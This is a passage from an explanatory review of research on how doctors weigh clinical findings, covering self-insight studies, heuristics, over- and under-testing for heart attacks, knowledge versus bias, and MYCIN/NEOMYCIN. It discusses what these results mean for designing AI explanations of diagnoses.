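| Diabetes | 7 | 0.15 | 20 / 2 |
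| Family history of heart disease | 7 | 0.06 | 7 / 0 |
| Evidence of hardened arteries | 6 | 0.09 | 6 / 0 |
| High blood pressure | 6 | 0.06 | 7 / 1 |
| Patient's attitude to treatment | 6 | 0.17 | 16 / 0 |
| Smoking | −3.5 | −0.09 | 3 / 11 |
| Occupation | 0 | 0.03 | 3 / 0 |
| Personality | 0 | 0.00 | 2 / 0 |

Family history shows the clearest mismatch between what doctors said and how they judged. Of the 34 doctors, 31 said that family history made them more likely to prescribe, and its median stated weight was 7 out of 10, but family history significantly affected the judgments of only 7 of the 33. Diabetes had the same median stated weight and significantly affected the judgments of about three times as many doctors.

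A weight can miss statistical significance without being zero. By a rough calculation, a finding needed a weight of about 0.14 to reach significance for a typical doctor here, so the regression may have missed many small but real influences. Diabetes is also well ahead of family history in the averages, which do not depend on that cut-off.

Evans and colleagues plotted every doctor's stated weight for every finding against the tacit weight, and the points formed a triangle. When doctors said they had ignored a finding, they mostly had. For example, most said occupation made no difference, and it significantly affected only three doctors' judgments. When they said they had used a finding, they might or might not have. Doctors' reports of ignoring a finding are therefore better evidence than their reports of using one. The researchers think doctors know which risk factors are medically relevant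 but find it too hard to weigh so many at once intuitively.

### What the accounts seem to be based on

Harries, the second author, reports the cholesterol task in her doctoral thesis, *Judgement Analysis of Patient Management* (1995), together with two others that involved many of the same doctors. In one, they decided whether to prescribe drugs to prevent migraine, and in the other, whether to prescribe hormone replacement therapy. In all three tasks, about four findings on average had a significant effect on a doctor's judgments. On the cholesterol task, the average doctor rated about two and a half more findings above 5 than had a significant effect.

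The correlation between a doctor's stated and tacit weights averaged 0.66 on the cholesterol task and 0.69 on the migraine task. So the doctors were far from ignorant about themselves, but their accounts were a poor substitute for the fitted weights. When Harries put the stated weights into the formula for the cholesterol task, they explained 21% of the variation in the ratings, compared with 42% for the fitted ones. (The comparison favours the fitted weights, which the regression had chosen to suit those same ratings.)

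Inconsistent judgment might explain part of the mismatch between the doctors' stated and tacit weights, but it is unlikely to be the main reason. When the doctors rated 30 of the cholesterol cases again, about ten months later on average, the correlation between their old and new ratings was only 0.35, compared with 0.71 for the migraine cases. Yet their stated weights matched their tacit ones about equally well on both tasks. The overrating also depended much more on the finding than on the doctor. The doctors as a group tended to overrate the same findings, which suggests a shared belief about what ought to matter.

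Harries then tested whether doctors were reporting what they had looked at. Thirty of them judged 100 of the same patients again, but this time the findings stayed hidden until the doctor pressed a key. The doctors typically looked at six or seven findings per patient. For the 19 whose policies had changed little since the first session, the stated weights correlated 0.65 with how often they looked at each finding and only 0.46 with the regression weights.

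The gap probably exaggerates the difference somewhat. Researchers can count looks exactly but must estimate weights from erratic ratings, and error in a measurement lowers its correlation with everything else. Harries also points out that doctors may not have based their ratings on remembering where they looked. The same idea of what should matter could have guided both where they looked and what they said.

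Doctors may know their policies but be unable to put them into numbers, in which case they might still recognise them. Harries, Evans and Dennis, in *Measuring Doctors' Self-insight into their Treatment Decisions* (2000), asked 32 GPs to pick out their own policy from a set that included their colleagues'. The GPs were no better at finding the policy they had stated than the one derived statistically. If they firmly knew their stated policy, one would expect them to recognise it more easily. The paper also reports the experiment with hidden findings, and concludes that doctors' self-knowledge may consist of knowing how far they attend to each piece of information.

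Earlier recognition experiments had more encouraging results. Harries describes two by Reilly and Doherty in which students judged job offers or potential room-mates and later picked out their own policies far more often than chance would predict. But recognising your own policy takes less self-knowledge when people's policies differ widely, as tastes in room-mates do. Doctors share a training, and their policies can look much alike.

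### Do the results carry over to real diagnosis?

These experiments may understate how well doctors know which findings decided their judgment. The patients were invented and their findings varied independently, which broke up the usual combinations that doctors' illness scripts depend on. Harries's review of earlier research gives some support for this concern, since students in one of Reilly and Doherty's experiments reported their weights more accurately when the information was correlated as it is in real life.

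Real cases pose a different problem, because the findings can be so strongly correlated that it is difficult to separate their weights. This happened in *Capturing judgement strategies in risk assessments with improved quality of clinical information*, a study of nurses that built its scenarios from real patients. Doctors sometimes judge written cases much as they judge real ones. Harries cites a study in which rheumatologists' ratings of real patients correlated 0.9 with their ratings of the same patients on paper, and another, on ear infections, in which real and paper diagnoses agreed only moderately.

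Critics also object to the linear formula because it gives each finding one fixed weight. A doctor might consider family history only in patients whose cholesterol is already worrying. That doctor would be right to call family history important, even though its average effect was small. Information distortion, which Nurek, Kostopoulou and Hagmayer call a robust finding, is another reason to doubt fixed weights in diagnosis. Harries tested whether non-linear reasoning explained the overrating and concluded that it did not. Doctors whose ratings closely fitted the linear formula also overrated findings.

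Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) also criticise the linear formula in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*. They think older research underestimated self-knowledge by assuming that everyone weighs up all the information. They had members of the American public choose 100 times between two homes or two films, each described by nine attributes, and fitted several possible methods of choosing to each person's decisions. Only 40% had used the full weighing method. The weights people stated correlated with those fitted to their choices at 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and at 0.57 in a study of films.

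As a control, Morris and colleagues showed each person's choices to an observer and paid the observer to guess the weights. The observers' guesses were less accurate than the choosers' own reports, by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films, so the choosers seem to have had some knowledge that the observers lacked. A correlation of 0.66 among doctors does not by itself show such knowledge, because doctors who recited the textbook would get many of their own weights right.

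The results of the two lines of research are closer than they seem, since the doctors' 0.66 lies between the results for films and for homes. People choosing a home may also find it easier to report how they chose. About half the people in those studies relied on a single attribute (though the correlations stayed high without them), and the researchers had told everyone in advance to notice how they chose. Unlike people choosing a film, doctors also have textbooks on what should matter, and they may sincerely repeat the textbook answer when asked what decided their judgment.

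The last objection is that deciding on a prescription differs from making a diagnosis. A doctor who thinks a patient is at high risk may still withhold a drug because of its cost or the patient's wishes. So Harries had 36 doctors judge the risk of heart disease as well as how likely they were to prescribe. Again, only about four findings on average affected a doctor's judgments of risk. Her review also covers a study in which participants judged the severity of patients' rheumatoid arthritis, a question about disease rather than treatment. For 49 of the 89 participants, a formula that gave every finding the same weight predicted their judgments better than their own stated weights did.

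Judgment analyses of diagnosis itself are small and mainly compare doctors with one another. In *Using the method of judgement analysis to address variations* (2012), Hancock, Mason and Murphy had eight hospital doctors decide whether each of 40 patients had suspected heart failure. They also asked the doctors to rate the importance of various factors, but did not report how these ratings compared with the fitted weights. The claim that doctors misreport how they weigh findings in diagnosis is therefore inferred mostly from related kinds of judgment. The inference is reasonable, but less secure than the result for prescribing.

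### What an AI would copy from a doctor's account

If a developer interviewed GPs about cholesterol drugs and designed an AI's explanations to match their answers, the explanations would give family history as much prominence as diabetes. Most GPs would probably recognise this as their own way of thinking, but it would misdescribe how the Plymouth doctors made decisions.

An AI that weighs findings the way doctors believe they should might still be good medicine. A family history of heart disease does raise a patient's risk, and a computer can easily weigh 13 findings at once. But the developer would have to defend the choice on medical grounds, and couldn't justify it by saying that doctors reason this way, because they may not.

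Copying the tacit policy instead would not show the doctor's reasoning either. *Do physician outcome judgments and judgment biases contribute to inappropriate use*, a study protocol, points out that a linear model can predict a physician's judgments accurately without necessarily showing what the physician was thinking. Neither policy shows how much weight a finding deserves. *Clinical Judgment Analysis* explains that researchers can compare a doctor's weights with "correct" ones only when they have an independent way to establish the patient's true condition. For a heart attack, likelihood ratios from patients with confirmed diagnoses come close to providing such a standard.

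Interviews are still useful to a developer. If the weights doctors state mostly reflect what they look at, those weights are decent evidence about which findings a doctor will want to see on the screen. They are weaker evidence about how to rank those findings, and the pathologist in Xie's interviews asked for a ranking. Because of the triangular pattern, a developer can be fairly confident in leaving out a finding that doctors call irrelevant, but should check the ones they call important against data.

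### Whose policy?

Doctors differ in how much weight they give each finding, so even a perfect method of recovering those weights would leave the developer with many different sets. On a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (full agreement), the Plymouth doctors' agreement was 0.25 when they ranked the 130 patients for cholesterol treatment and 0.56 on the migraine cases. Doctors still disputed the value of cholesterol drugs in the early 1990s, which probably explains some of the difference between the two scores.

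Doctors' stated policies can also be more alike than their tacit ones. Harries calculated how far the doctors would have agreed on the cholesterol cases if they had followed their policies without random variation. Agreement was 0.46 with the tacit policies and 0.62 with the stated ones. On the migraine task, the two figures were almost equal. A developer who relied on interviews could therefore underestimate how much doctors differ.

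Smoking raises the risk of heart disease, which seems a reason to treat, but only three of the 33 doctors were significantly more likely to prescribe for smokers. Eleven were significantly less likely to, and smoking had no significant effect on the other 19. In the interviews, some doctors said that treating a smoker's cholesterol was a waste of money because the smoking would outweigh the benefit. Others hoped to use the drug as leverage by withholding it until the patient changed. The researchers paraphrased a third view as "why help someone who is unwilling to help themselves?" The doctors who were less likely to treat smokers also tended to be less likely to treat overweight patients, which Evans and colleagues took as a sign of moral judgment.

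Averaging the policies does not solve the problem. The average weight for smoking was −0.09, so an AI that copied it would count smoking slightly against every patient, although most of the doctors did not. It would also make the moral views of a minority look like a medical consensus.

Separating the estimate of risk from the decision to treat would remove some of the disagreement. The doctors in Harries's risk study agreed more about patients' risk than about whom to treat. They prescribed only for patients they considered at high risk, but some withheld the drug from smokers in that group. Doctors may also use different findings for different questions about the same patient. According to *Judgement analysis of case severity and future risk of disability*, Irish GPs emphasised biomedical signs when judging how severe a patient's back pain was, and motivation and self-esteem when judging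 the risk of future disability. A template taken from one kind of judgment may therefore be wrong for another.

Disagreement remains even when the question is purely diagnostic. The table shows the relative importance of four of the eight findings for the doctors in Hancock and colleagues' study. The scores for all eight add up to 100.

| Finding | Three consultants | Three middle-grade doctors | Two junior doctors |
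| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lungs on chest X-ray | 26 | 6 | 43 |
| Heart rate | 22 | 4 | 11 |
| Crackles in the lungs | 9 | 24 | 4 |
| History of coronary heart disease | 3 | 22 | 6 |

With so few doctors, these figures describe individuals more than grades. They still rule out simply copying the most senior doctors, because the consultants agreed little with one another. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, they scored 0.25 with one another and 0.47 with the middle-grade doctors, whose weights were very different. Nobody had established the correct diagnosis for the cases, so the study can't show whose weights were best. *Clinical Decision-Making for Heart Failure in Kosovo*, a similar analysis with 14 doctors, also found "odd and wide variations" in the signs that influenced the diagnosis.

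A developer could avoid choosing between doctors by taking the weights from a clinical guideline, but doctors may not recognise the result as their own reasoning. *Factors influencing prescribing decisions in the treatment of depression* (Smith, Gilhooly and Walker, 2003) compared the prescribing policies of 40 Scottish GPs with guideline recommendations. The guidelines emphasised how long the symptoms had lasted more than the GPs did. The GPs also gave weight to particular symptoms, such as thoughts of suicide and disturbed sleep, and to what treatment the patient wanted. An explanation based on the guidelines would have given these GPs less information about some of the factors they cared about, even if its recommendation was sound.

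## When do doctors' shortcuts help, and when do they mislead?

The GPs in the cholesterol study relied on about four of the 13 available findings. Some psychologists think a doctor who ignores most of the information can be as accurate as a formula that uses all of it. But research on hospital records suggests that doctors' shortcuts lead them to test the wrong patients for heart attacks. Whether a shortcut helps or misleads depends in large part on which findings the doctor uses.

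### Three questions about a patient with chest pain

In the mid-1980s, doctors at a small rural hospital in Michigan sent 90% of their patients with suspected acute heart disease to the coronary care unit, although only 22% of these patients had a heart attack. Green and Mehr (1997), in *What Alters Physicians' Decisions to Admit to the Coronary Care Unit?*, tried to improve these decisions with the Heart Disease Predictive Instrument, a regression formula that turns seven findings into a probability. In alternate weeks for a year, residents had pocket cards with the probabilities. The cards made no difference, with residents choosing the coronary care unit for 57% of patients in the weeks with cards and 53% in the weeks without.

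Both figures were far below 90%, because the rate had already dropped before the trial, after Green described the instrument at a departmental conference. In later interviews, the residents could not recall the probabilities but could recall the findings behind them. Green and Mehr concluded that the residents had probably learned which findings to look at, and that a simple rule could have done the rest. As an example they gave a rule that psychologists now call a *fast-and-frugal tree*, a short series of yes-or-no questions in which any answer may settle the decision:

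1. Does the electrocardiogram show a change in the ST segment, a part of the trace that can shift when heart muscle is short of blood? If yes, the patient goes to the coronary care unit. If no, the doctor moves to question 2.
2. Is chest pain the patient's main complaint? If no, the patient goes to an ordinary bed with heart monitoring. If yes, the doctor moves to question 3.
3. Is any other finding from the instrument present, such as an earlier heart attack or the use of nitroglycerin for chest pain? If yes, the patient goes to the coronary care unit. If no, an ordinary bed is enough.

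If the 58-year-old man's electrocardiogram had an ST change, he would go to the unit on the basis of the first question alone, regardless of his sweating and high cholesterol. A fast-and-frugal tree with three questions has four possible endings, while a tree that uses all three questions for every patient has eight. With seven questions, the trees have 8 and 128 endings, respectively.

When Green and Mehr applied the tree to the hospital's records, it picked out the patients with heart attacks about as well as the full instrument did and as the residents did after the conference. An even simpler rule, which sent anyone with more than two of the seven findings to the unit, did about as well. But Marewski and Gigerenzer (2012), in *Heuristic decision making in medicine*, say that the tree beat both the instrument and the physicians. They appear to mean the physicians of the mid-1980s, since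 the later residents did about as well as the tree.

This is weak evidence for the tree itself. Nobody taught it to the residents or observed them using it. Green and Mehr scored it afterwards on 292 patients from one hospital, of whom only 59 had a heart attack. They also counted only heart attacks as correct predictions, which may have put the instrument at a disadvantage because it predicts a wider group of heart conditions.

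The cause of the residents' improvement is also uncertain. More than two years passed between the early and later records, and the residents changed in the meantime. But private physicians at the same hospital kept using the unit about as much as before, which makes a hospital-wide change a less likely explanation. In an editorial on the study, *Making Decisions About Admitting Patients to Coronary Care Units*, Hagen (1997) doubts that the intervention was as simple as one talk, because the residents also had months of informal feedback.

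The instrument's makers had used statistical analysis to select the seven findings from 57, so the tree doesn't show that doctors' intuition picks the right findings, either. Green and Mehr believe that doctors often attend to findings with little diagnostic value, and that a rule's accuracy depends much more on choosing the right findings than on how the doctor combines them.

### Why ignoring information can improve a prediction

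Marewski and Gigerenzer give a statistical reason why short rules can work. Adding a finding to a regression never worsens its fit to past patients, because the extra weight can be adjusted to match their records. But some of what it matches may be coincidence. Suppose that three of the 59 patients with heart attacks happened to have a sore elbow. A formula with a weight for sore elbows may treat them as a warning sign, and will then do worse on new patients. Statisticians call this *overfitting*, and a rule that leaves out sore elbows can't make this particular mistake. The risk of overfitting is greatest when a formula has many weights and is fitted to few patients, or when chance strongly affects the outcome.

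Marewski and Gigerenzer cite comparisons by Brighton across many sets of data, mostly not medical. A rule that relied on the single best distinguishing piece of information usually predicted new cases better than more elaborate machine-learning methods. Claims for simple rules are often more modest in medicine. A decision tree for choosing which children with pneumonia need a particular antibiotic asked only about age and days of fever. It had a sensitivity of 72%, meaning that it picked out 72% of the relevant patients. A scoring system based on regression reached 75%, but the tree was much easier to use.

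They also accept that a rule can ignore too much. As a rule uses more findings, its accuracy on new patients tends to rise and then fall, and the best number of findings depends on the data.

Doctors may well reason in this way. Marewski and Gigerenzer report that Dhami and Harries fitted a fast-and-frugal tree to GPs' decisions about cholesterol drugs, and that the tree matched those decisions as well as a regression did. But like the linear formula, the tree may match the decisions without showing how the doctors reached them. Checking whether it predicts new decisions would be a better test.

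Some shortcuts protect the doctor more than the patient. Marewski and Gigerenzer suggest that sending 90% of patients to coronary care was a defence against lawsuits rather than a failure of reasoning. A doctor who sends a heart attack patient to an ordinary bed may be sued, while one who sends a patient to coronary care unnecessarily probably won't be. An AI trained on such decisions would learn the same caution, even though it doesn't face lawsuits.

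### Separating a doctor's mistakes from private knowledge

To find out whether doctors use the right findings in practice, researchers need to know when a doctor is wrong. Suppose a computer model calculates a high risk of heart attack for a woman, and her doctor sends her home without a test. The doctor may have overlooked the danger, or may have been right because of something that isn't in the record, such as how well the patient looked.

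Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2019), in *Diagnosing Physician Error*, studied this problem using 246,265 visits to the emergency department of a leading American hospital between 2010 and 2015. They looked at which patients doctors tested for a new blockage in the arteries of the heart, which they call a heart attack for short. They counted stress tests, which monitor the heart while it works harder than usual, and catheterisation, in which a cardiologist guides an instrument into the arteries and can open a blockage with a small tube called a stent. They did not count electrocardiograms and troponin tests, because doctors order them on the slightest suspicion. Doctors tested patients in 2.9% of visits, and 14.6% of those tests led to a stent or bypass surgery, which Mullainathan and Obermeyer treated as a positive result.

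They trained a model on about three quarters of the patients to predict which tests would be positive. It had access to 16,405 variables available at the start of a visit, including age, sex, the main symptom, past diagnoses and procedures, old laboratory results and vital signs (measurements such as blood pressure). They compared its predictions with the doctors' decisions, mostly in the remaining quarter.

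Over-testing was the easier error to show, because the tested patients had results. Only 1.1% of tests were positive in the fifth of tested patients with the lowest predicted risk, compared with 42.9% in the highest fifth. Doctors may have had private reasons to suspect a blockage in the low-risk patients, but those suspicions were usually wrong. Testing cost about $1.35 million per year of life saved in the lowest fifth and $46,000 in the highest. By the common limit of $150,000, 62% of all tests were poor value.

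Under-testing was harder to prove. Doctors tested only 38% of the patients in the highest-risk group, but the model clearly overestimated the risk of the others. Its predictions implied that testing the untested high-risk patients would have produced 2,738 positive results, in a part of the data where doctors had found 266. When Mullainathan and Obermeyer added electrocardiograms for the patients who had them, the predicted risk fell for 97.5% of patients, so the doctors did have important information that the model lacked.

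Mullainathan and Obermeyer therefore used the model only to choose which cases to examine, and judged the doctors by what happened to the patients. The table shows how they checked three reasons that might justify a decision not to test.

| Possible defence | Check | Result in the highest-risk patients |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The doctor knew that the risk was really low | Count serious heart problems and deaths within 30 days | 8.3% of untested patients, well above the 2% at which guidelines favour testing |
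| The doctor saw the risk but thought the patient unfit for treatment | Count only untested patients who had no electrocardiogram, which a doctor who suspected heart trouble would have ordered | 4.3% |
| Testing would not have helped | Compare patients who arrived during shifts that tested more and shifts that tested less | One-year mortality about 2.6 percentage points lower on the highest-testing shifts than on the lowest |

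The comparison of shifts works as a natural experiment because patients don't choose which staff will be on duty when they arrive. Patients' recorded characteristics were similar across shifts, although unrecorded differences remain possible. More testing had no significant effect on health for patients as a whole, and only those at high risk benefited.

A doctor who earns money from each test has a reason to test too many people, but no reason to leave the patients at highest risk untested. Finding both errors in the same hospital therefore suggests that doctors are misjudging risk. Asking them to test less would not correct this. On the shifts where doctors tested least, the testing rate fell from 3.0% to 0.4% for the lowest-risk patients, but also from 32.3% to 5.8% for the highest-risk patients.

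### What the doctors left out

Mullainathan and Obermeyer then looked for patterns in the misjudgments. They built regression models ranging from very simple to very complex, using LASSO, a method that keeps some variables and drops the rest. The model that best predicted the test results had 224 variables, while the one that best predicted whom the doctors would test had 49.

The larger model's extra information helped predict which tests would be positive but had almost no relation to the doctors' decisions, as if the doctors had not used it.

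When several variables overlap, LASSO chooses among them somewhat arbitrarily, so 49 is not a count of the findings a doctor has in mind, and the gap between 49 and 224 means more than either number. The extra variables also added little on average, raising the share of variation in test results that the model explained from 21.8% to 22.7%. A small average gain can still matter a great deal to a patient whose danger shows up only in the neglected variables.

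This is consistent with Marewski and Gigerenzer, who describe predictions getting better and then worse as variables are added. Here, predictions of the test results improved up to 224 variables, then got worse because of overfitting. The model learned from 5,188 tested visits. A single doctor learns from far fewer, so using a short list may be reasonable given that limited experience, but an AI trained on thousands of patients has less need to do so.

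Doctors weighted the 49 variables in the smaller model fairly well. Variables more strongly related to a positive test were generally also more strongly related to the decision to test (R² = 0.43, where 1 would be a perfect match). Chest pain was the obvious exception. It raises the risk of a blockage, but it affected the decision to test even more. At equal predicted risk, patients with chest pain were 16 percentage points more likely to get a test.

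A little of that extra testing may have been justified. Mullainathan and Obermeyer's 2021 appendix shows that tests of patients with chest pain were positive about 3 percentage points more often than the model predicted, a result of borderline statistical significance. By a rough calculation, that difference would account for about 2 of the 16 points.

Mullainathan and Obermeyer also estimated risk from one category of information at a time, such as symptoms or demographics. The full estimate already takes every category into account, so if doctors weighted symptoms correctly, the symptom estimate should not help to predict their decisions once the full estimate is known. A positive coefficient on a category's estimate means that doctors gave that category too much weight, and a negative coefficient means that they gave it too little.

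| Category | Coefficient | Doctors' weighting |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Symptoms | 0.860 | Much too heavy |
| Demographics, such as age and sex | 0.139 | Too heavy |
| Past diagnoses | 0.046 | Slightly too heavy |
| Past procedures | −0.053 | Possibly slightly too light |
| Past laboratory results and vital signs | −0.209 | Too light |

A patient whose symptom estimate was 1 percentage point higher was 0.86 points more likely to get a test, with the other estimates unchanged. Demographics had a much smaller effect. Patients in the top quarter for symptom risk were 5.3 points more likely to get a test than other patients with the same overall risk, while those in the top quarter for demographic risk were 0.8 points more likely.

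Mullainathan and Obermeyer attribute this pattern to salience. A doctor notices a patient's age, sex and symptoms at once, but has to work to interpret a long series of old laboratory values. However, the researchers did not measure the doctors' attention. They expected these details to stand out partly because doctors learn to open a case presentation with age, sex and main complaint. Their example of this style, from the *New England Journal of Medicine*'s case records, is "A 43 year old man with chest pain".

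So the usual opening consists of the kinds of information that the doctors overweighted. Nobody has shown that the format causes the overweighting, and both could come from the same view of what matters. But an early impression can distort how a doctor reads later findings, and an AI explanation that opens the same way might strengthen a habit that already leads to errors. It would present past laboratory results, which deserved more attention, much later or not at all.

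### Counting a typical symptom twice

Chest pain is salient, but it is also representative, meaning that it is more common in people with a heart attack than in people without one. Mullainathan and Obermeyer tested a theory of how representative findings mislead, based on a model of stereotypes by Bordalo and colleagues. The theory says that a doctor judges the risk of a blockage in a patient with a given symptom as follows:

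judged risk = P(blockage | symptom) × g( P(symptom | blockage) / P(symptom | no blockage) )

P(blockage | symptom) is the true probability of a blockage in patients with the symptom. The fraction in the brackets is the symptom's likelihood ratio, and g is a function that increases with it. A doctor is right to use the likelihood ratio, but the true probability already includes it through Bayes' theorem, so the mistake is counting it twice.

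The appendix gives ratios for an example. Among patients who turned out to have a blockage, 65% had come in with chest pain, compared with 6.93% of all patients, a ratio of 9.33. The ratio for nausea was 0.34. Comparing with all patients instead of those without a blockage changes the ratios little because blockages are rare. The theory does not specify g, so suppose it is the square root. Suppose also that a doctor tests anyone whose risk seems to be 2% or more.

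| Patient | True risk | g | Judged risk | Doctor's decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chest pain, otherwise healthy | 1% | √9.33 = 3.05 | 3.1% | Tests unnecessarily |
| Chest pain, some other risk factors | 3% | √9.33 = 3.05 | 9.2% | Tests correctly |
| Nausea, diabetes and earlier heart disease | 3% | √0.34 = 0.58 | 1.7% | Wrongly does not test |

The same habit leads to both over-testing and under-testing. The real ratio for chest pain is probably lower than 9.33, because the hospital could find blockages only in patients it tested, and it tested patients with chest pain far more readily. Any model that learns from doctors' decisions has the same problem.

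Nine of the 16 symptoms that Mullainathan and Obermeyer examined had a ratio above 1 in the hospital's data. When they added another risk estimate, calculated from these nine alone, the coefficient for symptoms in general fell from 0.89 to 0.27, so most of the excess weight was on these typical symptoms.

That result may largely reflect chest pain again. The group with the highest scores on the new estimate made up 7% of patients and was 16.2 points more likely to get a test, almost the same figures as for chest pain. Chest pain is both salient and typical of heart attacks, so it can't show which of the two qualities misleads doctors.

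### Limits of the hospital study

The detailed results come from one hospital. Mullainathan and Obermeyer repeated part of the analysis on more than four million emergency visits by patients with Medicare, the US public insurance mainly for older people. They again found both too much testing and too little. The gap in complexity was larger, with 21 variables for predicting doctors' decisions and 299 for predicting test results. But insurance claims don't include laboratory values or shift times, so the researchers could neither confirm that doctors neglect laboratory values nor repeat the natural experiment with shifts.

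Unrecorded information is a bigger problem for the psychological findings than for the evidence of over-testing and under-testing, which Mullainathan and Obermeyer could check against what happened to patients. The hospital's data included only the symptom that the triage nurse considered most important. Two patients with "chest pain" may differ in ways the doctor can see, such as whether the pain spreads or whether they are sweating. Some of the apparent overweighting could therefore be doctors responding to details missing from the data. Mullainathan and Obermeyer describe this part of their work as exploratory and its results as suggestive.

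Fear of lawsuits is another possible explanation. A doctor might estimate the risk correctly and still test a patient with chest pain more readily than one with nausea, because a missed heart attack would be harder to defend after such an obvious symptom. The records include the doctors' decisions but not their estimates of risk, so they cannot rule this out.

### Do doctors lack knowledge instead?

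According to *Clarifying the muddle*, a 2026 paper on cognitive biases in medicine, many position papers and guidelines treat these biases as a primary cause of medical error. Researchers including Norman, Schmidt and Mamede think this underrates the importance of knowledge.

Norman, Monteiro and colleagues (2016) review the research in *The Causes of Errors in Clinical Reasoning* and conclude that teaching doctors to recognise biases does not reduce errors, but helping them reorganise what they know has small but consistent benefits. Errors also become less likely as expertise and knowledge grow.

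A lack of knowledge can look like a bias. A review of 100 diagnostic errors attributed only about 3% to missing knowledge and most of the rest to faulty reasoning. Mamede, Goeijenbier and colleagues (2020), in *Specific Disease Knowledge as Predictor of Susceptibility to Availability Bias*, object that such reviews show what went wrong but not why. For example, a doctor may give too much weight to a striking finding because they don't know that another disease can also cause it.

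They tested this with 62 internal medicine residents in Rotterdam, using *availability bias*, the tendency to choose a diagnosis because it comes to mind easily. The residents first read cases with suggested diagnoses and rated how likely each diagnosis was to be correct. The diagnoses included hepatitis and inflammatory bowel disease for some residents, and a heart attack and a brain disorder caused by vitamin deficiency for others.

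All the residents then diagnosed the same eight new cases. Four resembled the diseases in one set and four resembled those in the other, but the correct diagnosis was always a different disease. One patient, for example, had coeliac disease, which can look like inflammatory bowel disease. A resident who had recently seen inflammatory bowel disease might wrongly diagnose it in this patient.

Finally, the residents had up to two seconds per finding to decide whether it belonged to a given disease. The researchers split the residents into two equal groups by how well they judged the findings that distinguish similar diseases. The table shows how often, out of four cases, residents gave the tempting wrong diagnosis.

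| Residents | After seeing the similar disease | Without seeing it | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Less knowledge | 0.97 | 0.61 | 0.35 (p = 0.06) |
| More knowledge | 0.35 | 0.52 | −0.16 (p = 0.28) |
| All | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.10 (p = 0.43) |

After seeing the similar disease, the less knowledgeable residents made almost three times as many of these errors as the more knowledgeable ones (p = 0.001). The two groups had similar clinical experience and spent about the same time on each case, so more careful reading is unlikely to explain the difference.

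But the experiment did not produce a clear availability bias in the residents as a whole, and even in the less knowledgeable group the increase narrowly missed statistical significance. The best evidence for the researchers' account is that the effect of seeing the similar disease differed between the groups (p = 0.03). The residents also differed in knowledge before the experiment, so a related ability could have protected the more knowledgeable ones. Mamede and colleagues report that teaching doctors more about the diseases reduced the bias in an earlier experiment of theirs, which makes a causal role for knowledge more likely.

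In the hospital study, more experienced doctors matched their tests more closely to patients' risk. This is only a correlation, but it fits the idea that they had learned which findings matter.

In practice, the two accounts overlap. Knowing which findings separate one disease from another seemed to protect the residents, and that is close to knowing the findings' likelihood ratios. A doctor who neglects an old laboratory value may not have noticed it, or may not have known what it implied, and the hospital records look the same either way. The chest pain case is harder to explain by ignorance, since every doctor knows that chest pain can mean a heart attack, although some may not know how often it has another cause.

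*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, concludes that knowledge gaps and biases contribute to diagnostic failure to a similar degree.

### What this means for copying doctors

The research on fast-and-frugal trees supports copying the form of a doctor's shortcut, which is a few clinical findings checked in order of importance, but it gives no reason to choose those findings based on doctors' habits. Where a short tree predicts as well as a complex model, a developer could use the tree instead, and its questions would fully explain its answer.

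Mullainathan and Obermeyer's results are a reason not to copy the weights doctors give to findings. An explanation that ranked findings as the doctors in their study did would put chest pain too high and past laboratory results too low. Doctors would probably learn more from an explanation that showed what they tend to miss. Since 224 variables are too many to list, it could group those with small effects, for example by showing how much the patient's past blood tests together raised the estimate.

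If errors come mainly from missing knowledge, warning doctors about bias will do little good, and the explanation should instead supply the findings that separate the likely diagnoses. Supplying these findings is also a sensible precaution against order effects. The 2026 review likewise predicts that AI will help most when it gives doctors relevant knowledge and helps them distinguish between diagnoses without adding to their mental load, but it found no study that had tested this directly.

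When doctors neglect a laboratory result, a developer could find out whether they overlooked it or didn't know what it meant by showing some of them the result without comment and others the result with its likelihood ratio. If the result alone corrects their estimates, they had overlooked it, but if the correction requires the ratio, they hadn't known what the result meant.

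## How can an AI's explanation be made to follow a doctor's order?

A developer can build the order of a doctor's reasoning into the program, rearrange the output of a finished model, or get a language model to write as a doctor would. Building it in is the oldest approach and dates from when programmers wrote medical knowledge by hand.

### MYCIN and NEOMYCIN

MYCIN, a Stanford program from the 1970s, diagnosed serious infections and recommended treatment using if-then rules from human experts. *MYCIN and NEOMYCIN* (Sotos, 1990) describes how the program could explain itself at any point in a consultation by listing the rules it was considering. The list was accurate because the program ran on those rules. But when William Clancey used the rules to teach medical students, he found that they left out much of what a student needed.

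Suppose a rule about meningitis has the conditions "the patient is over 17" and "the patient drinks heavily", in that order. The program checks the age first, so it never asks whether a small child drinks. The rule does not include this reason for the order, so a student who reads it learns which findings lead to the conclusion, but not why the program asks about age first.

To solve this problem, Clancey and Letsinger, in *NEOMYCIN*, took the diagnostic strategy out of MYCIN's medical rules and stored it as *meta-rules*, which concern what to do next and mention no particular disease. For example, a meta-rule might be to look for a finding that separates two diseases when both are still possible. If the program then asks a patient with a headache about a stiff neck, it can give a strategic reason (the answer helps tell meningitis from migraine) as well as a medical one (meningitis often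 causes a stiff neck).

MYCIN searched exhaustively, working down from general categories to specific ones. Clancey (1986) considers this good enough for the few diseases MYCIN covered but unrealistic for medicine in general. NEOMYCIN also included diseases that doctors might confuse with meningitis, so it could show students how to form hypotheses, group the competing ones and choose between them. This approach is close to Elstein's description of diagnosis as a guided search.

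NEOMYCIN's strategy came from studying one physician in a limited area of medicine, so its order was that physician's. A bigger obstacle today is that most models learn from data and have no separate strategy to display. CoDE-ACS, for example, takes in all its inputs at once. With a model like this, the developer has to add any clinical order afterwards.

### Regrouping the scores of a model that uses records

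The simplest approach is to rearrange the feature attributions. With many attribution methods, including the widely used SHAP, the model's average output plus the scores of all the findings equals the output for a given patient. A developer can therefore group the inputs under the headings of a case presentation, such as history, examination and tests, and add up the scores under each heading without changing the total. The doctor then sees something like a case presentation with a number beside each item.

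A group total can hide a conflict, however. If swollen legs count 0.6 towards heart failure and wheezing counts 0.6 against it, the examination scores zero and looks uninformative. The display should also show the strongest findings on each side. Some inputs, such as the hour of arrival, don't belong in a case presentation, but the numbers no longer add up if the developer drops them. The display should list these inputs on a separate line.

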